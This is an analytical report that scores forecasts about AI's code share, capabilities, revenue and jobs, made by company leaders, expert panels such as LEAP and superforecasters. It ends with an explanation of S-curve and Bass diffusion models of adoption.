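The forecast missed by a wider margin for software as a whole. Nobody seems to have measured AI's share of the world's code, but Anthropic describes itself as one of the heaviest users of its own technology. If AI wrote around 50% of Anthropic's code in autumn 2025, its share worldwide was almost certainly lower. The worldwide share has probably not reached 90% since. Even if a fifth of all code came from companies where AI writes everything, AI would have to write 87.5% of the rest to bring the total to 90%.

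| What "the code" means | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | True for a minority of teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run only once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Nearly right |
| All merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | True about 9 to 12 months late |
| All software | Unmeasured, almost certainly under 50% | Missed, and probably still untrue |

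Amodei judged his forecast more favorably. In September 2025 he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". He later told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research was more troubled by the "absolutely true" claim than by the missed deadline, because Amodei never clearly withdrew the claim and journalists repeated it.

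Even a correct forecast of AI's share of the code would be a poor measure of programmers' productivity. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's week and AI does 90% of that work, with no extra time for review, the engineer saves 36% of the week, so output can rise to about 1.6 times its previous level (1/0.64). Agents that also test and repair code can save more time. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

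People also still direct most of the work. In September, Campbell (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work. Claude wrote over 90% of the code that month. In his original talk, Amodei had said that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do and whether its design was secure.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor rates this forecast mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In late 2025, many Anthropic employees still thought Claude wrote worse code than their colleagues did, which suggests that AI had not overtaken every human even in coding, one of its strongest fields.

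In 2025 Musk revised his forecast, saying that digital superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". His deadline is therefore the end of 2026. By mid-2026 Claude had far outdone skilled researchers at some well-defined tasks, but Anthropic still saw large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue.

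Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a more modest forecast in January 2025, saying that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Mid-level engineers receive a goal and work out the method themselves, so Claude's results on open-ended tasks are a reasonable test. Its success rate on the hardest of these tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76% in May 2026, which implies about 26% in November 2025. By that standard, Zuckerberg's forecast missed by only a few months. However, the figures come from Anthropic's systems and do not show when Meta had a comparable one.

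Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic but not a company leader, forecast in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR measures this kind of ability by how long a person would need for tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours around March 2026, and the later Mythos Preview reached at least 16. Schrittwieser's forecast therefore came true a few months early. It was easier to check than Musk's because it was stated in hours and an outside organization was already measuring this ability.

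### Forecasts of AI at work

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" start working for companies that year and noticeably change how much those companies produce. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and fixing a software bug. AI Forecast Ledger grades Altman's forecast as a miss.

That grade is fair for companies in general. Answers on revenue and staffing from the finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues imply that AI raised productivity by only 0.6% in 2025. The grade is harsh if Altman's phrase "the first" agents means that changes at a few companies are enough. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer had been flat for four years and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. Altman also said only that this "may" happen, so it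 is unclear how likely he thought it was.

Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars were much further off. In April 2019 he told Tesla's investors that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in Austin, Texas, with a small number of cars and an employee in each. Musk had earlier promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, but the company missed that deadline.

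Anthropic's forecast of its own sales was accurate. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported that the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, so the forecast was about 6% too low. Anthropic had also told investors that its annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, and it reached $65 billion that month.

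This forecast was easier than the others because two of the quarter's three months were over when it became public in early June. Still, repeating the first quarter's $4.7 billion would have missed by more than half, because sales were growing so fast.

### Forecasts about jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The one-year mark passed with no such rise, and American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained...*). The forecast is still open because its five-year window runs until May 2030.

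The economist in that headline, Peter McCrory, found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He did find weaker hiring of young people in the exposed jobs, which fits the direction of Amodei's warning but not yet its scale. McCrory does not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027.

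Part of the forecast may never be possible to score. Unemployment has an official monthly figure, but Amodei did not say which jobs count as entry-level or give a starting point for measuring the loss. He also said "could" instead of giving a probability. If he meant a one-in-four chance, unemployment of 5% in 2030 would hardly count against him. His emphasis has also shifted, so anyone scoring the forecast has to choose one dated version. In January 2026 he called AI a general substitute for human labor, in May he suggested that people's work would expand into whatever AI could not do, and in June he was again warning of lasting job losses.

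Altman told a conference in Sydney in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and that his "intuitions were just off", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Retracts AI Job Cut Prediction*. He put no number on what he had expected, so the size of his error is unknown.

Other leaders have continued to make short-term forecasts. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would completely automate white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest (Fortune, 2026). McCrory's analysis makes this look unlikely, since he found no occupation in the US Labor Department's list in which Claude handled every task.

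### Does the error grow from capability to jobs?

The table sorts eight of these forecasts by what they were about. It counts revenue as adoption, because it measures paid use.

| Target | Forecast | Last date given | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Schrittwieser: AI works alone for eight-hour days | Mid-2026 | True, a few months early |
| Capability | Zuckerberg: AI equals a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | A few months late, judged by Claude |
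| Capability | Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Adoption | Anthropic: $10.9 billion in quarterly revenue | End of June 2026 | Reached; forecast 6% too low |
| Adoption | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | About 9 to 12 months late at Anthropic; missed for all software |
| Adoption | Altman: agents change companies' output | End of 2025 | Arguable at AI companies; missed in general |
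| Adoption | Musk: over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | First small service four and a half years late |
| Jobs | Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, 10–20% unemployment | May 2030 | Open; unemployment 4.2% in June 2026 |

Errors seem to grow as forecasts move from capability to adoption to jobs, though the evidence is thin. The two capability forecasts with a fairly clear standard were off by months, while three of the four adoption forecasts were off by about a year or more on at least one reasonable reading. For jobs, the only assessment so far is Altman's own statement that he had expected too much too soon.

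The pattern is plausible because adoption and jobs depend on decisions made outside the AI company, and each further step can cause delay. The code forecast is an example within a single technology, since Claude was writing nearly all the code at the company that built it long before AI could have done so everywhere.

The evidence in the table is not conclusive. Musk's two forecasts are among the worst in their groups, so part of the pattern may reflect who made the forecasts. The revenue forecast does not fit the pattern, probably because it was made only weeks ahead and Anthropic could see sales coming in. The jobs forecast still has more than three years to run.

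### What leaders gain from a bold forecast

Company leaders need investors to believe in fast growth. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, described a plan to sell about 801 million shares to the public at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion, and each extra dollar on the share price would add about $800 million.

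Bold forecasts may also help AI companies recruit. These companies pay staff partly in shares, which would be worth more if the forecast rapid growth happened. Ambitious researchers may also want to work where they expect the most important systems to be built.

Leaders also want to influence policy, and Amodei is open about it. He told Axios that he was speaking out to jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing. In the talk where he made the code forecast, he called controls on exports of advanced chips "quite essential". The argument for those controls is stronger if very powerful AI is two or three years away than if it is twenty. Someone who wants to warn the public also has a reason to describe a plausible bad outcome, which listeners may mistake for the most likely one.

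None of this shows that Amodei was insincere. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and admitted that this was against his economic interest. But employers can read a warning that AI may replace half of entry-level staff as a reason to buy AI, so the warning can work as advertising even if it is honest.

Incentives do not push every AI company leader toward the same forecast. *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman called a jobs apocalypse unlikely in the same week that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke of a real possibility that AI would displace labor on a very large scale. Both companies need investors and staff. A forecaster who adjusted every leader's statement downward for hype would have to decide whether to adjust Altman's downward too, or upward because it may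 have been meant to calm customers and voters.

Where a leader makes a statement is a better guide to its reliability. Redwood Research trusts precise claims in Anthropic's technical documents more than Amodei's spoken remarks, because those claims are subject to more safeguards against error. American investors can also sue over false statements in a prospectus. Amodei's "absolutely true" came from an interview, while the figure of over 90% for September 2026 came from a prospectus.

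### What leaders know that others don't

Anthropic's staff used its Mythos Preview model internally before the public release. One of the company's standard tests requires a model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anyone who sees such a result early has an advantage in forecasting what AI will be able to do in the next few months, and sales figures give a similar advantage in forecasting revenue.

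Inside information helps only if the leader uses it carefully. Anthropic could count how much of its own code Claude wrote, but the date Amodei forecast was still off by about a year, and he then described the current share too vaguely to be useful.

Private information is much less useful for forecasting employment. Anthropic can't learn from its unreleased models whether a bank in Ohio hires fewer trainees. McCrory can draw on 18 months of Anthropic's internal economic research, but his test of the effect on unemployment also needed public government statistics. He and Amodei both work for Anthropic but have reached very different views of the next few years.

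### Why scorecards of famous forecasts mislead

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had graded three forecasts by current AI company leaders (Amodei, Musk and Altman), all as misses. The site's only hit was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are often the most extreme. Suppose leaders make 100 forecasts in a year. Ninety are routine ones about sales or the next model, and 63 of these come true. Ten are startling, and one comes true. The leaders were right 64% of the time, but a scorecard of only the startling ones would put their accuracy at 10%. Taylor found that most forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI's progress, but acknowledges that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most.

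Forecasts with earlier deadlines are settled first, which adds to the distortion. Only five of the Ledger's 12 forecasts had been settled, all with deadlines in 2025 or earlier. A leader who expected the same development in 2030 has not been graded yet, so the early results mostly cover leaders who named early dates.

Scoring forecasts only as hits or misses also hides how far off they were. Amodei's code forecast and Musk's robotaxi forecast would both count as misses, although Amodei's came true at Anthropic within about a year of its deadline and Musk's was still far from true more than four years after its deadline. Leaders who make only vague forecasts can't be scored at all, which is why Redwood Research worries that criticism of missed forecasts will discourage leaders from making specific ones.

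Leaders' own accounts are just as selective, but in their favor. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That is a small margin for a ten-year forecast, but it would make his missed six-month forecast about code count as correct. In his 2025 talk, he also recalled predicting around 2019 that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both things happened, but without a full record of his predictions from that time, nobody can tell how many others he has forgotten.

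The eight forecasts in the table are also a selection, mostly of famous ones, so they cannot show how often AI leaders' forecasts are right. To estimate that, researchers would have to ask many leaders the same questions on a fixed date and keep every answer, as LEAP does with its panel.

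## Do independent experts and superforecasters forecast AI better than insiders?

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, LEAP, has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions about AI, with a set date for each forecast. The early results do not favor independent forecasters. Most groups underestimated AI's abilities and revenue, superforecasters by more than experts. Company leaders overestimated them, though their errors were often smaller. The independent groups' cautious forecasts have been more accurate on jobs and economic growth, where little has changed so far.

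### Staff at AI companies do not forecast like their leaders

According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary of the first three surveys, the panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the same questions. Superforecasters have a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

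In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), panellists forecast most quantities by giving a median, which the outcome should exceed half the time, and a 25th and a 75th percentile. They also write down their reasons, and experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The institute reports the middle answer in each group. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, with a 25% chance that the share would be below 9%.

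The institute compared each pair of the four expert groups on the 68 forecasts where a higher answer clearly meant either more or less AI progress, making 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. So people who work in the AI industry forecast much as economists do, even though industry insiders are reputed to be optimistic about AI and economists doubtful.

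Company leaders expect much faster progress than any of these groups. *Introducing LEAP* collects their predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been "rapid", with AI outcompeting any human software engineer and compressing years of research into days or weeks. The average expert's answer was 23%, which is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. While Amodei was warning of 10–20% unemployment, the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with the 6.8% implied by past trends.

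The gap had not closed by spring 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The question defined AGI as a system that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Leaders use looser definitions, which explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain two decades of it.

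If industry staff and economists agree, working in AI does not by itself make people expect rapid change. Leading a company may, for example because leaders need to persuade investors. Or journalists may quote the leaders who make the boldest claims, while a survey counts everybody equally.

LEAP is weaker evidence about staff at the leading laboratories, because only 20 of the 76 industry panellists work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 gave higher forecasts than everyone else in their group, they would raise the group's median only to a level that 18 of the other 56 members also exceeded, and a test on groups this small could easily miss the difference. The panel may also underrepresent engineers who expect superhuman AI within two years, since they may see little point in joining a three-year survey.

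Forecasts differ much more between individuals than between professions. A quarter of experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. Across all the questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. A single economist's or engineer's forecast therefore mostly reflects that person's views rather than their profession's.

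Superforecasters differ from experts in a more consistent direction. The Forecasting Research Institute found their forecasts statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of cases, lower in 26% and higher in 4%. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

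### Most forecasters expected too little of AI's abilities

The first deadlines have now passed, and AI has reached some of the later targets early. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. The table combines Todd's figures with the institute's.

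| Question | Deadline | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | End of 2030 | Experts 75%; public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | End of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | End of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours; superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
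| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | End of 2025 | Most panellists 4% | 5.7% |

The experts' clearest miss was on FrontierMath, where AI passed their forecast for 2030 about four years early. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, was more optimistic than most panellists but still forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, and AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he did not know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although on such tests it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

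The programming result is less solid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, a level the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. But one reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. The experts clearly guessed too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

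Before the survey ended, AI had nearly reached the task length that the median expert forecast for the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the record on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to rise by 1.9 hours by the end of the year. It rose by 1.6 hours within three weeks, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

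AI researchers were even further off in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Many of these researchers knew how the systems worked, so technical knowledge alone did not prevent a very large error. Todd did little better, giving AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

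Superforecasters have since revised their views more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 panellists in summer 2025, and again the following spring, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and by 0.20 among experts. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. Good forecasters are willing to revise their views, but this also means that anyone who relied on the superforecasters' 2025 answers was using forecasts that soon changed.

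### A more optimistic group got the benchmarks roughly right

People who expected fast progress made better forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts from 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Most followed the site, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their outlook was therefore closer to that of builders than to that of LEAP's median expert, though many did not work for AI companies.

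| Test | Score when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. The group's forecasts were about seven points too low on average, so even these unusually optimistic people underestimated AI's progress. They underestimated it most on Cybench, partly because some of them thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests.

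FrontierMath allows a rough comparison with LEAP. The AI Digest group expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, Todd and most other LEAP panellists forecast lower scores for the end of 2026. The AI Digest group was more accurate here, even though it forecast earlier.

Still, forecasters in the group who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored no better on the tests, and slightly worse, than those who expected them later. A person can expect AI to improve quickly over one year and also expect the last steps to take decades.

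### Revenue beat forecasts, but work hours are a less certain miss

The optimists made their largest error on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from the previous August. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the 3.4-fold growth they forecast to that figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains some of the error but leaves more than $8 billion unexplained.

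They were also overconfident. Epoch AI reports that some respondents gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70% to 87% for the five tests.

Superforecasters underestimated AI revenue for 2026, and according to Todd so did *AI 2027*, a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress. This is evidence against the assumption that enthusiasts exaggerate adoption. The enthusiasts did overestimate public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. High revenue also does not show that most firms have changed how they work, because it can come from heavy spending by a small number of customers.

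The panel's error on work hours may come largely from the survey question. Most panellists expected generative AI to assist 4% of American work hours by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues disclose that the survey showed panellists a starting value of 2%, from an early version of the study that supplied the data. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and the institute now uses the midpoint, 4.1%.

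Panellists who saw 2% and forecast 4% were predicting that use would double. Between November 2024 and the end of 2025, it grew by 39%, from about 4.1% to 5.7%. If panellists had seen the revised figure of 4.1% and still predicted a doubling, they would have forecast 8.2%, which is 2.5 points too high. If they had instead added the same two percentage points, they would have forecast 6.1%, which is only 0.4 points too high. Their miss of 1.7 points is therefore poor evidence that they expected too little growth.

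Forecasts for later deadlines may even err in the opposite direction. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, nine times the starting value shown on the screen. The Harvard tracker stood at 5.3% in August 2026, so the share would have to more than triple in a little over four years to reach 18%.

### How far can Todd's ranking be trusted?

Todd is open about his own misses, but he is not a neutral judge. He is a LEAP panellist, he chose which questions to discuss, and in March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. A finding that almost everyone's forecasts were too low supports that argument. The ranking might have been different if he had chosen questions on robotaxis, electricity and white-collar jobs.

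The scoring date also favors Todd's conclusion. If a panellist forecasts $90 billion in revenue for the end of 2026, it is clear by July that the forecast was too low. A forecast that is too high can't be marked wrong until the deadline, and Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue may be one of these. Early scoring can therefore record more low misses than high ones, even if equal numbers of forecasts turn out too low and too high.

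Leaders did not answer LEAP's questions either, so ranking them against the panel means comparing forecasts of different things. Todd suggests reading leaders' forecasts of six months as six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits that range if he meant Anthropic's own code, which took 15 to 18 months, but not if he meant all software. Musk's robotaxi forecasts do not fit, because the robotaxis were years late.

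The correction is useful for statements about what AI systems will soon be able to do. But Todd based it on a look back over about 18 months, which is too short to show how many developments forecast to take six months end up taking two or three years. The correction also doesn't cover longer forecasts. Multiplying a five-year forecast by the same factors would give a range of five to 15 years, too wide to help most planners.

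For forecasts of jobs and growth, the ranking is reversed for now. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or gross domestic product (GDP) by this point, and there has been none. Leaders who warned of mass unemployment usually said it would take several years, so their forecasts can't be judged yet.

### Groups agree on growth and disagree about what powerful AI would do

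People who are good at forecasting AI's abilities may not be good at forecasting its effects on the economy. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical progress, where extending a trend often works. Their record on politics, the economy and culture is worse. Most of the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, one of the best-known early scenarios, held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

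From October 2025 to February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person first gave an overall forecast for the American economy, then gave the chance of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and a new economic forecast for each case. This separates forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of its economic effects. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, at the same cost and reliability.

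In most of the analysis, the researchers combine the industry and policy samples as "AI experts". The table gives each group's median forecast. The growth figures are yearly averages over the five years ending on the date shown.

| Group | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | GDP growth, 2050, if AI progress is rapid | Adults in the labor force, 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
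| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The groups' growth forecasts for 2030 are almost identical, and all are close to the recent rate of 2.4%. Economists still gave moderate or rapid AI progress a combined 61% chance. They attributed the small economic effect mainly to slow adoption, and several compared AI to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts the researchers collected were lower, at around 2%.

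The groups' forecasts differ only when they are asked to assume rapid AI progress. In that case, AI experts expect economic growth of 5.3% in 2050, while economists expect 3.5%. Since both were told to assume the same progress, they must disagree about how it would affect the economy.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run disagreement comes mainly from different views about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less from different views about how soon it will arrive. An example with partly invented numbers shows how this can happen. An economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance, which was the economists' average, and expects economic growth of 3.5% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't, for an overall forecast of 2.55%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises that forecast by only 0.15 percentage points. Keeping the chance at 14% but expecting 7% growth in the rapid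 case, the upper end of a typical economist's range, raises it by 0.49 points.

This finding limits the value of AI developers' inside knowledge, which helps them predict how soon capable AI will arrive but not how employers, customers and governments will respond to it.

The industry sample is too small to show how builders as a group see the economy. Even a random sample of 27 people would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way on a share of 50%, and these 27 were not a random sample of AI workers. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The table also combines industry staff with policy researchers, so it doesn't show which of them expects growth of 5.3%. None of these forecasts can be checked before 2030.

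### Do experts favor their own technology?

Experts predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, either because they understood AI better or because people tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field. A 2022 tournament helps distinguish these explanations because it also covered technologies that progressed slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest held from June to October 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Overall, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were about equally accurate.

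The groups tied overall, but which group did better depended on the technology. The next table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For AI, the table gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
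| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists rated the AI results about two and a half times as likely as superforecasters did, but both groups gave each result less than a 50% chance.

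Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and specialists 0.60 million.

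In all six cases, specialists expected more progress in their field than superforecasters did. If specialists were more accurate on AI mainly because they knew more, they should also have been more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The pattern fits a bias towards optimism about their own field, which reduced their error where progress was fast and increased it where progress was slow. Their better record on AI therefore does not prove better judgment, and relying on their optimism could lead to large errors if AI adoption is slow, like progress in carbon capture, rather than fast, like the rise in AI test scores.

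But the evidence for such a lean is thin. The three language tests all depended on the same improvement in language models, so the six cases are closer to four independent ones. Superforecasters may also expect less change than other people in general, perhaps because caution is usually right on the geopolitical questions they became known for. LEAP gives some support to that explanation, because its economists expected about as much of AI as its computer scientists did, although AI is not the economists' own field. On one question, superforecasters even expected more than experts did. They forecast that AI-discovered drugs would bring in 45% of sales from newly approved American drugs by 2040, while experts forecast 25%.

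A better test would be to ask climate specialists about AI and AI specialists about hydrogen. If specialists lean toward optimism about their own field, AI specialists should be more optimistic than climate specialists about AI and less optimistic about hydrogen. If superforecasters are just cautious, both groups of specialists should be more optimistic than superforecasters about both topics.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual superforecasters and specialists were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but on average they failed to beat either a no-change forecast or a continuation of the current trend. Those simple methods had an advantage on many of the 38 questions, which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have failed on the AI tests. Combining people's answers improved accuracy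 a great deal, and there was weak evidence that the median forecast beat a no-change forecast, though it did not beat the trend forecast.

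## Can diffusion models and trend lines replace insider opinion?

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual superforecasters and specialists did no better on average than simply extending the current trend. Trend lines also aren't biased by insiders' financial or career interests. Over six months to a year, they have been about as accurate as firms' own expectations of AI adoption. Longer-term forecasts depend on how many firms will ever adopt AI, and early adoption figures contain very little information about that.

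### How the S-curve and the Bass model work

A diffusion model is an equation for how adoption of a new technology rises over time. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up as the technology spreads, and slows again when few potential adopters remain. On a graph, this makes an S-shaped curve that flattens at a ceiling, which is the share of firms or people that ever adopt the technology.

Everett Rogers explained this pattern in 1962 by dividing adopters into groups, from the innovators who go first to the laggards who go last. In 1969 Frank Bass turned the idea into an equation, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, write as:

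F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

F(t) is the share of eventual adopters that have adopted by time *t*. Multiplying F(t) by the ceiling gives the adoption rate. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, measures how readily firms adopt regardless of what others do. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. A firm that has not yet adopted does so at a yearly rate of *p* + *q*F(t). If *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38, that rate is 3% at launch and 22% once half of the eventual adopters have adopted.

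Those two values are a common rule of thumb, but past products vary widely. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes, puts the mean of *q* between 0.38 and 0.53. *Predicting future insurance markets* (Maier and Scherer, 2026) draws its starting assumptions about electric cars in Germany from a broad collection of past products. Converted to ordinary units, the middle of its range is about 0.003 for *p* and 0.25 for *q*. The table shows the share of eventual adopters that each pair of values gives.

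| Values | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Fastest growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.03, *q* = 0.38 | 33% | 81% | 97% | Year 6 |
| *p* = 0.003, *q* = 0.25 | 3% | 12% | 34% | Year 17 |
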